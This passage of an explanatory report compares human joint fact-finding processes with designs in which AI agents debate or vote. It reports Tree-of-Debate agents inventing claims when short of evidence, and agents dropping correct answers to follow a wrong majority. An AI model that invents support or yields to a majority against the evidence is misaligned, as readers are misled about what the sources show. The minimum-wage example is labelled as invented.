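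Karl and colleagues call this a success because the parties avoided a lawsuit and agreed on a plan. They don't report how the fish or the flood defences fared afterwards. The order of work is still worth copying, because the parties fixed their criteria before they saw the comparison, so neither side could easily change its standards to suit the findings.

### The Pebble mine

Pebble Limited Partnership wanted to mine gold and copper near the headwaters of a major salmon fishery in Bristol Bay, Alaska. According to Ground Truth Alaska's *Keystone Center Dialogue on Pebble Mine*, the company hired the Keystone Center, a Colorado organisation, in late 2007 to convene panels of independent scientists. The panels were to assess the company's studies of conditions in the region before any mining, and everyone could then draw their own conclusions about the mine.

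Keystone's staff knew the method. Todd Bryan, a senior associate there, had written a 2011 paper with Adler on joint fact-finding. But the company was paying for Keystone's work, and the panels were reviewing research the company had already commissioned. Washington Examiner's *Panelists to review Pebble Mine science* reports that some conservationists and fishermen called it "bought-and-paid-for science".

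The Associated Press' *Researcher withdraws from Pebble study review* describes how two scientists left shortly before the panels met in October 2012. David Montgomery, who had written about salmon runs, resigned because he thought nobody could judge whether the studies were adequate without a mine plan. Bryan replied that studies of existing conditions did not need one. Keystone dismissed Daniel Schindler, an authority on Bristol Bay salmon, for co-writing an article that urged the EPA to protect the region. Bryan believed Schindler could have been objective but would have lost half the audience. A partisan with the right knowledge had helped the Maine group to agree, but the Pebble organisers gave up some of the best available knowledge to look neutral, and many opponents rejected the process anyway.

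Eight conservation groups, including NRDC, asked Keystone to withdraw. NRDC's press release *Conservation Groups Call on Keystone Center to End Review of Pebble Mine* (2012) quotes their letter, which argued that no amount of analysis could change the fact that the mine was "in the wrong place". Nine tribes and various fishing groups also opposed the dialogue and had asked the EPA to veto the mine.

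The panellists turned out to be quite independent. Alaska Public Media's *Pebble Review Panel Finds Flaws With Baseline Studies* (2013) reports that one of them thought the bird study was adequate as a list of species but useless for detecting later changes. Another called the work on how animals used their habitat "insufficient". The consultant responsible for the bird study said the company had not given his team the budget for newer methods.

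A month earlier, the EPA had published a revised assessment, which concluded that a mine could affect major salmon streams. The company called the assessment "deeply flawed" because it assumed a hypothetical mine. So both the company and a scientist who had left its review had complained about the lack of a real plan. If the parties had framed the questions together, they would probably have had to start by asking for that plan.

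In the end, the EPA and the courts decided the matter. In 2023, the EPA barred large mines from dumping waste in the relevant watersheds, and the company and the state of Alaska sued. A federal court upheld the ban on 1 December 2026, according to Trustees for Alaska's *Court upholds hard-won victory against Pebble mine* (2026), a press release from lawyers on the winning side. The ruling came about 19 years after the company hired Keystone.

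### Conditions and objections

Adler's conditions for success include a sponsor who stays neutral, specific factual questions, a clear link to the official decision, enough time and money, and the main parties' agreement to take part. Pebble lacked several of these. It also helps if no party has a more attractive alternative. The parties in San Jose faced a lawsuit if they failed to agree, whereas the mine's opponents hoped for an EPA veto and had little to gain from a dialogue.

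One objection from critics is that the parties have unequal resources. A mining company can pay for years of research and send staff to every meeting, while a fishing family can't. Practitioners reply that the parties can share control of the process even if they can't share the cost equally. The San Jose contract did this, and Adler suggests a common fund with contributions from government, industry and civic groups. In Maine, the EPA's funding mattered because residents would not have regarded a process financed by the mill as neutral. These arrangements can reduce suspicion, but volunteers still have to find the time to take part.

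Another objection is that many disputes are really about values. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative concedes that shared results do not guarantee agreement, since people will still value different things and interpret the data differently. It claims only that the parties will understand the situation better. That seems right, but it may not satisfy someone who fears that taking part will make a project look respectable. Besides its appeal to values, the letter about Pebble included a factual claim, that the risks were unavoidable, which a fair process could have examined.

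Joint fact-finding can also become a way to put off a decision, though it need not take long. The parties to a dispute over how much water Californian farms could save helped choose five scientists and the questions put to them. The scientists deliberated for two and a half days in 1998 and recommended incentives instead of a list of approved practices. Adler reports that their approach became the basis for $100 million in grants and loans.

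*Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon* (Susskind, Camacho and Schenk, 2010) describes a much slower case. The Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River supplies water and power but harms species downstream. A joint programme to manage it cost about $11 million a year. Three experimental floods indicated that seasonal changes in flow greatly helped the humpback chub, an endangered fish, but the dam's long-term operation did not change. After 13 years, the programme had not stabilised the ecosystem or made much progress on the conflict.

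Susskind and colleagues blame the programme's design. Congress had not said which goals mattered most, and the programme neglected six accepted practices, including joint fact-finding itself. They may be right, but if practitioners credit the method when a case goes well and blame poor execution when it goes badly, no case can count as evidence against the method.

Only controlled evaluation could settle this, and there is very little of it. Most of the evidence consists of case studies and practitioners' experience, and the case studies are often written by people close to the cases. Susskind, for example, founded the Consensus Building Institute, which supplied the facilitators in Maine. The Californian water dispute offers a rough comparison, because earlier talks had ended without a result before the panel succeeded. But the later talks also had a critical deadline, which may have pushed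 the parties to agree. A proper test would randomly assign similar disputes to joint fact-finding or the usual procedure, then check both whether people signed the findings and whether the findings held up. Practitioners could fairly object that no two disputes are much alike and that nobody can force the parties to take part.

### Japan and South Korea write about their past

Joint history commissions face a harder task, because official historians have to write about events that are part of each country's national identity, and they can't run a new study to settle a point. In October 2001, Japanese prime minister Junichiro Koizumi and South Korean president Kim Dae-jung agreed to set up a joint history project. It began in 2002, with separate groups for ancient, medieval and modern history.

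The historians made some progress on the distant past. Japanese accounts had described a "Japanese Headquarters" at Imna, in the south of the Korean peninsula, in ancient times. By the end of the second round in 2010, both sides agreed that nobody had used that name in the fourth century. They still disagreed widely about Japan's occupation of Korea and the Second World War. On these subjects, the reports print papers by historians from each country instead of one agreed history. Kahneman and Hertwig handled their disagreement in the same way, by writing separate discussions. Readers can see what each side thinks, but must work out for themselves exactly where the two accounts conflict and which has the better evidence.

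The project also had trouble with the last step, handing over the result. After the first report in 2005, South Korea wanted both countries' textbooks to reflect the findings. Japan refused, and the project stopped until the two governments revived it in 2007. In 2010, the head of the Korean team said the committee would ask that textbook publishers remove the passages about Imna, but its recommendations were not binding. The governments had agreed to do the research without settling how they would use it, though the manuals tell conveners to decide this at the start.

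### What AI agents can borrow

Some of this carries over to AI agents with assigned positions:

- **Shared questions.** The agents can agree on what they are trying to find out before they argue. The choice matters, as it did in Maine, where the question the group picked could not settle what people most wanted to know about the mill.
- **A common evidence base.** Agents can work from the same documents, and some AI designs begin this way. Each side needs to be able to add to the collection, or the agents may end up like the Pebble panels, reviewing a body of research that one party had put together.
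- **Separation of facts from choices.** The agents can fix the criteria for a good decision before they compare the evidence, as the San Jose group did, and leave the decision to people.

The disagreements list and the dissenting letter are also easy to copy.

When AI agents stand in for the parties to a dispute, the process no longer depends on the parties' consent. In cases handled by CAO, the World Bank Group's ombudsman, any party can leave the mediation at any stage. Being able to leave gives the weaker side some power, and a refusal to take part is also informative. When nine tribes opposed the Pebble dialogue, their opposition made it clear that the process lacked local support. An AI agent instructed to argue for the tribes would have taken part anyway, and that sign would have been lost.

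Agents also have no stake in the outcome. Someone who lives beside a paper mill has a strong reason to question a convenient assumption, because the group's decision will affect them. They may also know things about the place that no document records. People may accept an unwelcome finding more readily if they helped to choose the expert. A joint account by AI agents might be just as accurate, but the people in the dispute would not have that reason to accept it.

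## How do AI agents with opposing instructions write one account?

Kahneman and Hertwig negotiated their own rules, and the Maine coalition revised its rules after a year of meetings. AI agents can rarely do either. Whoever builds the system decides in advance what each agent argues, what it can read, when it speaks and who writes the final text.

### The designer's choices

The simplest way to get several agents is to run several copies of one model. In a review of 151 debate methods, Motger and colleagues found that 81.5 per cent used the same model for every agent in a debate and 27.8 per cent mixed models (some tried both). Using copies lets an experimenter be fairly sure that any improvement comes from the debate and not from a stronger model. But copies probably share the same gaps and errors.

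The designer also decides what each agent defends. In just over half of the methods, the agents received no character or viewpoint. Other designers assign a profession, a temperament or a stance, and Motger and colleagues consider stance a practical way to force disagreement. One system for detecting fake news assigns agents to prosecution and defence, then swaps their sides between rounds. An assigned stance can also cause disagreement that the evidence does not justify.

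Only 6 per cent of the methods let agents look things up in documents or databases. In most of the others, agents argue from the question itself and what the model learned in training. That may be enough for a maths problem, but it is not enough for an account whose claims must be traceable to sources.

The order of speaking matters too. ChatEval, in which three agents assess a piece of text, comes in three versions. In one, the agents speak in turn, so the last one reads the others' opinions before giving its own. In another, all three write at once and then exchange messages. The third adds a summariser, which condenses each round. Motger and colleagues warn that early speakers can anchor later ones, and that few studies control for this.

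Some rule then has to turn the argument into a result. Of the 97 methods with a definite rule, 46.4 per cent used a majority vote, 20.6 per cent continued until the agents were unanimous (usually with a limit on rounds) and 4.1 per cent averaged the agents' numbers. Averaging automatically produces a compromise. A vote works for a multiple-choice question but cannot produce a paragraph that explains why informed people disagree. Only 3.3 per cent of all the methods had an editor to write up the outcome, and 6 per cent had a verifier to check statements.

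### Two sides and a moderator

In 2023, Du and colleagues published one of the first designs, which aims for a common answer. Motger and colleagues classify its agents as copies of one model with no assigned positions, which revise their answers and then settle any remaining differences by majority vote. This suits questions with one right answer, but the final answer leaves out any dissent.

*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) gave two agents opposite sides and put a human moderator in charge. In the main demonstration, two GPT-4 agents argued about whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research. They proposed ten topics and narrowed them to five, most of which paired a worry from each side, such as data privacy and the burden on small institutions. The moderator guided the agents but added no ideas. A topic qualified only if both sides could say something substantial about it,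 so, as with the vaccination essay, anything the opponents agree on may go unexamined.

SocraSynth also has a contentiousness setting, a number that sets how hard the agents should argue. It starts at 0.9, and the system divides it by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals. The debate ends when the number falls to 0.1, which allows at most twelve rounds, or earlier if the scores a language model gives the arguments start to drop. In the demonstration, the agents had three to five rounds and then wrote separate closing statements.

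Chang later lowered the setting to 0.3 to see how the agents would draft a proposal together. The agent in favour of regulation began to suggest self-regulation and industry-led certification, much as its opponent had. Chang attributes the change to the lower setting and mentions no new evidence. In another test, changing the setting alone changed GPT-4's position on gene editing for health. At 0.9 it wrote that gene editing "should NOT be allowed", at 0.5 it gave equal weight to the pros and cons, and at 0 it called the practice a "groundbreaking advance". A designer who wanted a balanced account might well choose 0.5, and would get false balance whenever the evidence favoured one side.

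### A controller that decides when to stop

In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) replaced the fixed schedule with an automatic controller called MACI. MACI adjusts contentiousness and sets a minimum standard that an argument and its evidence must meet to enter the debate. After each round, it measures the quality of the evidence and of the arguments, how far the agents' beliefs differ, and how much of their evidence they share.

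Each agent states its belief as probabilities, such as 60 per cent for dengue fever and 25 per cent for chikungunya. If p and q are the two agents' probabilities and m is the average of the two, their disagreement is:

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is 0 when the agents agree completely and 1 when they have no possible answer in common. If one agent thinks a claim 80 per cent likely and the other 20 per cent, D is about 0.28. The measure of shared evidence is the number of passages that both agents cited divided by the number that at least one of them cited. With both measures, the controller can detect agents that have come to agree without relying on the same evidence. It would probably miss an agent that had just copied its opponent's citations.

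When the debate stops making progress, the controller lowers the contentiousness and raises the standard for evidence. If progress does not resume and the evidence is good enough, it ends the debate. In a test on 1,500 medical cases using models from GPT-4o's generation, MACI's first choice of disease was right in 77.8 per cent of cases, compared with 73.9 per cent when contentiousness stayed high and 71.8 per cent when it stayed low. Those models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the gap may be different now.

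The rule is awkward for contested questions because, when two agents hold firm for good reasons, the controller treats the debate as stalled and prompts them to be more agreeable.

The other test of MACI has a related problem. It used 619 articles about political scandals, which Democrats and Republicans had rated for bias on a scale from −2 to +2. Chang and Chang counted any distance from the centre as error. MACI's average distance was 0.12, compared with 0.38 for a debate without the schedule. But a system that rated every article as perfectly neutral would have got the best score, however slanted the articles were.

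Along with its answer, MACI lists what to find out next, and a writing system should do the same. For a patient with suspected dengue, the list included questions about travel and bleeding, and blood tests for the virus.

### Papers that argue with each other

*Tree-of-Debate* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these designs to writing a literature review. It took pairs of scientific papers and assigned one agent to defend each paper and a third to moderate. All three agents ran on the same Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each defender had to argue that its paper made the better contribution, because asking which paper was more novel had produced shallower arguments.

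Each defender searches its paper for relevant passages of about three sentences and writes claims that cite them. It then reads its opponent's claims and searches its own paper again for anything relevant to them. The moderator picks subtopics from this material, and the defenders present a case on each one, respond and revise. The moderator splits a subtopic further if the arguments are still developing, a good question remains unanswered or neither side has clearly won. When the debate on every subtopic has ended, the moderator writes a paragraph on what the papers share and how they differ.

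Five researchers judged summaries of 100 pairs of papers from their own fields. They rated Tree-of-Debate much better than two simpler methods at explaining the papers' similarities and differences instead of just listing them, but hardly more accurate. The table gives the average share of sentences they judged factual.

| | Same task, different methods | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and introductions | 94.4% | 92.8% |
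| Agents debate with the same limited material | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| Agents debate and search the full papers | 95.4% | 92.4% |

Debate without searching made the summaries considerably less accurate than no debate. Kargupta and colleagues explain that abstracts and introductions contain too little for a detailed argument, so the agents start to invent things. Even with searching, defenders that ran out of evidence on a narrow point began proposing future studies or new methods. In a debate about two ways of prompting a language model, one defender suggested a study that would compare them on nested problems. Human opponents could treat that comparison as the crux of their disagreement and run the study. A reader of a finished account might mistake such a proposal for something in the papers.

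The four designs differ on almost every choice:

| | Du and colleagues | SocraSynth | MACI | Tree-of-Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Copies of one | Two copies of GPT-4, or GPT-4 and Bard | Two from different companies | Copies of one |
| Positions | None | For and against | None for diagnosis, partisan for news | "My paper is better" |
| Evidence | Model's own knowledge | Model's own knowledge | Retrieved passages that meet a standard | Passages from the agent's own paper |
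| Who ends the debate | Designer | Human moderator or the schedule | Controller | Moderator, branch by branch |
| Result | One answer, by vote | Two closing statements, or joint recommendations | Weighted average of probabilities | Moderator's paragraph |

In *ARGSBASE*, Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) bring a person into the debate and do not aim for a single conclusion. The user argues with two agents that run on different models, and a moderator makes sure the user speaks at least once every three turns. Another model stays out of the argument and keeps a running list of agreed points and open questions, much like the disagreements list in Maine. All 12 people who tried the system said it helped them consider several perspectives. The moderator struggled to apply all the turn-taking rules, so Turkstra and colleagues enforced some of them with ordinary code. A designer would be wise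 to enforce a veto or a limit on rounds in code too.

### Products that merge several models' answers

In 2026, companies offer tools that combine the work of several models. One is Fusion, from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many developers. OpenRouter's documentation, *Fusion Router*, describes a panel of models that answer in parallel and a judge model that lists their points of agreement, contradictions and blind spots. The customer's own model then writes an answer from the list. According to OpenRouter's product page, *Fusion*, the judge writes the answer itself. The difference matters because a separate writer might notice that the judge had misread a contradiction.

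vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes another version of Fusion, which makes a separate call to write the answer and records which models took part. Grok 4.20 has a mode in which the agents do talk to one another. According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, they discuss the question, and a leader agent draws the discussion together and presents the answer.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes two such modes in Researcher, the company's report-writing tool. In Critique, one model drafts a report, and another checks its sources, completeness and citations, then produces an improved version. The reviewer is supposed to strengthen the report without becoming a second author. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks graded by GPT-5.2, Critique scored higher than Researcher with a single model. The biggest gain was in breadth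 and depth of analysis (3.33 points), and factual accuracy rose by 2.58 points.

In the other mode, Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and differ. Microsoft keeps both reports for the user to read. The Japanese and South Korean historians' separate papers had no such summary.

Fusion and Council put the same question to every model, so they can reveal only disagreements between the models' default answers. If all the models share a mistaken view, the judge will probably list it as a point of agreement. Assigning the models opposing positions is one way to get that view challenged.

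### A fuller procedure

The following procedure combines parts of these designs with the human practices:

1. Write down the question and the criteria for judging an answer.
2. Ask each model for its default answer and save it.
3. Assign opposing positions. Give all the agents the same collection of documents, and let each agent add to it.
4. Have each agent write its main claims before it sees anyone else's. Every claim needs a source and a probability.
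5. Exchange the claims. Each agent names a finding that would change its conclusion, and together they pick a crux.
6. Search for evidence on the crux. Let the agents reply and revise for a fixed number of rounds, and stop early if a round brings nothing new.
7. Have an agent with no assigned position draft the account.
8. Show the draft to the debaters. Any of them may block a sentence by citing evidence against it. If the drafter cannot fix the sentence, a description of the disagreement replaces it.
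9. Check every sentence against its source.
10. Publish the account with any dissent, the assigned positions and the default answers.

Most of these steps have a human counterpart, but the AI designs include only some of them:

| Step | Human counterpart | AI designs |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the question | Maine's choice between how common cancer was and what caused it | SocraSynth's agents choose the topics |
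| Save first answers | Climate authors' private estimates | Possible wherever agents answer before they debate |
| Share the evidence | Studies commissioned jointly from trusted experts | Rare, as few methods search documents at all |
| Say what would change your mind | Predictions recorded before an adversarial collaboration | Not required in any design above |
| Draft one text | The facilitator's single text | Tree-of-Debate's moderator, Grok's leader agent |
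| Let opponents block a sentence | Co-authors who have to sign the article | Not part of any design above |
| Check the sources | Outside reviewers in Maine | Critique, and the 6 per cent of methods with a verifier |
| Print dissent | Kahneman's and Hertwig's separate discussions | Council's two reports, SocraSynth's closing statements |

Many of the omissions make sense for test questions with known answers, which don't need a dissent or a carefully worded paragraph, but they matter much more in a joint account. The lack of a veto may be the most serious, because it leaves the wording to an agent that nobody can correct. Tree-of-Debate's moderator condenses a tree of arguments into one paragraph, and neither defender can object if it misrepresents a paper. With a veto, though, an agent with an assigned position could keep objecting forever, so the procedure asks for evidence with each objection.

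### An invented example: the minimum wage

Suppose a ministry wants an account of whether minimum-wage rises reduce employment. This example and its studies are made up. The collection contains twelve studies, all about low-paid jobs after a rise of roughly 10 per cent. The agents therefore narrow the question to rises of that size, so that readers don't expect an answer about a 50 per cent rise. Both agents are copies of one model, whose default answer is that such rises have little effect on jobs.

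One agent has to argue that rises reduce employment. It opens by claiming that a 10 per cent rise destroys about 2 per cent of low-paid jobs, and cites four studies that compared whole regions. The other has to argue that they do not. It claims that a 10 per cent rise makes no detectable difference, and cites eight studies that compared neighbouring towns on either side of a regional border.

Each agent has to name a finding that would change its conclusion, which keeps them from spending several rounds on whose studies are better. Both choose the same test, which is whether the regions that raised the wage were already losing low-paid jobs, relative to the other regions, before the rise. If they were, the agent arguing that the rise reduced jobs would give up its 2 per cent figure. If they were not, its opponent would accept that the rise had probably reduced jobs. The agents search the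 four studies again. In three, the regions were already falling behind at about the same rate. The fourth has no earlier figures.

A drafter that only wants both agents to sign might write:

> Minimum-wage rises can reduce employment, although many studies find little effect.

Each agent gets half a sentence. Nothing in it is false, but it would have been just as true before the debate, and it leaves out what the agents found about the regional studies. Either agent can block the sentence by pointing to the earlier job figures. A better version is longer:

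> Raising the minimum wage by about 10 per cent probably has little effect on the number of low-paid jobs. Eight studies of neighbouring towns found no clear difference after one side raised the wage. Four studies of whole regions found a loss of about 2 per cent, but in three of them the regions were already losing jobs at that rate.

The agent arguing for job losses accepts the last sentence but still objects to "probably has little effect". The drafter cannot resolve this from the documents, so the account prints a dissent:

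> The studies of neighbouring towns may have missed some job losses. Employers across the border may have raised pay to keep their staff and then cut jobs as well. None of the eight studies recorded pay there. This dissent comes from an agent instructed to argue that rises reduce employment. Without that instruction, the same model answered that rises have little effect.

A human dissent usually means that somebody was unconvinced, but an agent may object only because its instructions require it to. The last two sentences of the dissent are there for this reason, and readers should judge the dissent by its content. They can check whether the eight studies left out pay across the border, and the ministry can commission a study that measures it.

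## Does debate between agents give more accurate answers than a vote?

The ministry in the minimum-wage example could have asked the model the same question ten or twenty times and taken the most common answer, which would have been cheaper than setting up an argument between two agents. A debate has to be more accurate than this kind of majority vote to justify the extra expense. Five agents that argue for three rounds write 15 answers between them. If they do better than a single answer, the cause may be the argument or just the extra attempts.

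Nearly all the experiments on accuracy use questions with an answer key, such as school maths problems and multiple-choice exams, where it is easy to take a vote and mark the result.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

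0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three agents each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five agents the figure rises to 83.7 per cent, even though no agent has learned anything from another.

If the three agents always make the same mistakes, the second and third votes add nothing and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time. Copies of one model probably fall between this case and full independence. If they all give the same answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time, which is half the gain that fully independent agents would give.

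Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for this loss. If N agents each make an estimate, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the group is worth only as much as this number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents' errors (ρ) is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly fewer than two. This calculation applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes.

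Voting also amplifies errors on yes-or-no questions when each agent is wrong more than half the time. If three independent agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. With more than two options, a vote can find the right answer even if most agents get the question wrong. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote will almost certainly do so as long as independent agents give the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

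Unlike a voter, an agent in a debate can change its answer after reading another agent's argument, which may be better or worse than its own. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu proved that, in their model of debate, the final answers are less accurate on average when more agents share a misconception. They doubt that adding different models will help much, since models are trained on similar data.

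### Why the average may not move

Choi and colleagues also have a theoretical result about the debate itself. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight, like the number of balls of one colour in an urn. The agent answers by drawing a ball. It then looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

Take three agents whose urns each hold seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. Each agent has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly, so on average 2.1 of the three new balls will be for the right answer. The expected share of right balls after the exchange is

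(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 9.1 / 13 = 0.7

which is where it started. A particular debate can go well or badly. If all three happen to answer correctly, the share rises to 77 per cent, and if all three are wrong it falls to 54. These movements cancel out on average, however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value is always its present value, a martingale.

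The result concerns each agent's belief, and a vote can become slightly less accurate after the exchange even when the average belief stays the same. In the urn example, a vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time before the exchange and about 78.0 per cent after it. Accuracy falls because the agents have all taken account of the same three answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agents start with identical beliefs and that each one hears all the others. Choi and colleagues show that the result can fail for three agents in a line or four in a ring, where some agents can't hear each other. In their experiments with such sparse networks, however, the average still stayed roughly flat. If the agents are different models, an individual's belief can drift in a predictable direction, but their pooled belief is still a martingale.

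The assumption that matters most for contested questions is that agents only count answers and never weigh the reasons for them. But real agents read each other's reasoning, and some designs also let them search documents or check claims with tools. If an agent with the wrong answer can see why an argument is right, the balls it adds will favour the correct answer and the average will rise.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate would improve if agents could not abandon a correct answer once they had given it. On a set of formal logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent. This method requires the answer key, so they also tried versions that protected whatever answer the majority favoured. The best of these averaged 76.3 per cent over seven tests, which beat ordinary debate but fell just short of the 76.9 per cent that the same model scored with a simple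 vote.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a simpler model of when debate should help. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with a fixed probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with a fixed probability b. Average accuracy then moves towards a / (a + b). If agents correct 30 per cent of their errors in each round but abandon 10 per cent of their right answers, accuracy moves towards 75 per cent. A team that starts at 60 per cent improves to 66 after one round, while a team that starts at 85 drops to 81. The same rates can therefore help weak agents and harm strong ones, so a result from one benchmark may reverse on an easier one.

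### Early gains and fairer tests

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more accurate than a single agent at arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies (recounted in Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, 2026). Because they compared debate with only one agent, the gain could have come from generating more answers rather than from arguing. In a 2024 re-test, Huang and colleagues gave the vote as many answers as three debating agents wrote in two rounds, and debate no longer had an advantage on school maths problems (described in Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, 2026). Smit and colleagues ran another re-test that year, and by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, systems based on debate beat a vote in only 21 per cent of comparisons.

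Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the tables of nine studies, including that one, which cover debate and other ways of letting agents communicate. In 123 comparisons, the communicating agents beat a single answer and the same study also reported a vote or something similar. In 53 of these, the agents did not beat that stronger alternative. Across all the comparisons with a vote or an equal budget, communicating agents were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap was 1.2 points where a study had matched some resource, such as the amount of text the models generated while thinking. Six of the nine studies set out to audit the claims made for agents, so the average describes these papers and may understate how well communicating agents do across the field.

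An equal comparison also has to count the time and money it takes for agents in a debate to read each other's messages. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for three rounds, the 15 answers used as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as about 22 independent answers would have. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) bases a theory on this trade-off. If an agent has a fixed budget, the tokens it spends on reading leave fewer for reasoning, so a vote does at least as well as debate unless the messages let the agent reach answers it could not have reached alone.

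On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, those five copies of Llama scored 56.7 per cent after debating. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that a vote would have scored 58.1 per cent for the same number of tokens, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More worryingly, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions after the debate, compared with only 2.4 per cent when they answered independently. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of confidence would therefore be much worse calibrated after a debate than before it.

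Choi and colleagues compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the answers the copies gave before reading one another's. The vote took less computation and scored higher on average across seven tests, with both of the models they tried. With Qwen2.5 7B, the whole gap came from the two maths tests. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99 per cent and the best overall debate design scored 76. That design was about a point ahead on the other five tests, which covered medicine, logic, common sense and people's preferences between chatbot replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote led on most of the tests, and there was no such split between maths and the other subjects. The experiment gives little reason to run the extra rounds of debate, although it doesn't show that voting is always better.

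Ferreira and colleagues ran a larger test with 23 open models, most of them small. For each model, they compared a three-round debate between three agents with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate and voting were equally accurate on arithmetic, school maths and the broad exam MMLU, but the vote scored 2.3 points higher on common-sense questions. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens. Agents did correct each other, moving from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong, but nine independent attempts raised accuracy just as much.

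Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent once the agents had read each other's first answers, and then stayed level through the fifth round.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Some models write tens of thousands of tokens while thinking, and after a few rounds the transcript becomes too long for the model to take in. The agent then returns an empty answer, which counts as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points, but the gap vanished when the researchers gave the models more room. Other results unfavourable to debate may contain the same error if nobody checked for it.

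Wunderlich and colleagues report the clearest positive result from comparing methods at similar estimated computing time. They tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Four agents that debated for two rounds beat a vote on ten answers by 1.3 points. Mixture-of-agents did better still, at 71.4 per cent. In this method, several copies of the model answer, a second layer of copies reads those answers and writes improved ones, and so on until a final copy writes one answer. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's lead could be due to chance. Mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7 points, and this lead is a little more convincing because it grew fairly steadily as the researchers added copies and layers.

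| Test | Models | Budget | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, seven tests | Qwen2.5 7B | Debate costs more | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, seven tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Debate costs more | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, four tests | 23 open models | Nine answers each | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Similar computing time | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

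Asking more than once improves accuracy in every row of the table. Having the agents also talk to each other raises or lowers it by a few points at most.

Averages like these can hide large differences between questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compares the methods question by question and finds that debate beats voting only slightly overall because many wins and losses cancel out. If someone could tell in advance which questions would benefit, they could use debate only for those. The paper's method for predicting this from three initial votes identified questions on which debate would do no harm, but not those on which it would help.

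### Where discussion did better

The largest improvement was on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), teams of agents had to work out which characters in a puzzle were knights, who always tell the truth, which were knaves, who always lie, and which was a spy, who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. On puzzles with four characters, the share solved completely rose from 17.3 per cent before the debate to 69.3 per cent after it. With eight characters, it rose from 3.3 to 36.0 per cent.

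Some of the gain may not be due to debate. When the agents could not agree on a character, GPT-5, a stronger model than the debaters, could break the tie. But tie-breaking can't explain why the agents' individual answers also improved, from 35.3 to 77.1 per cent fully correct on the small puzzles. That improvement doesn't look like a martingale either, since in a martingale expected accuracy would stay the same from round to round. The main comparison has no group of agents that work through the characters one at a time, with as many chances to revise, but never see each other's messages. Without that control, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from working step by step.

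The agents in these puzzles also gave in to majorities. When most of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the stronger models, got the character right after discussion in 34.4 per cent of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6 per cent.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* also reports that discussion gave more accurate answers than a vote. Teams of four different models, some strong (such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and some much weaker, answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

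| | Vote | Discussion | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% |

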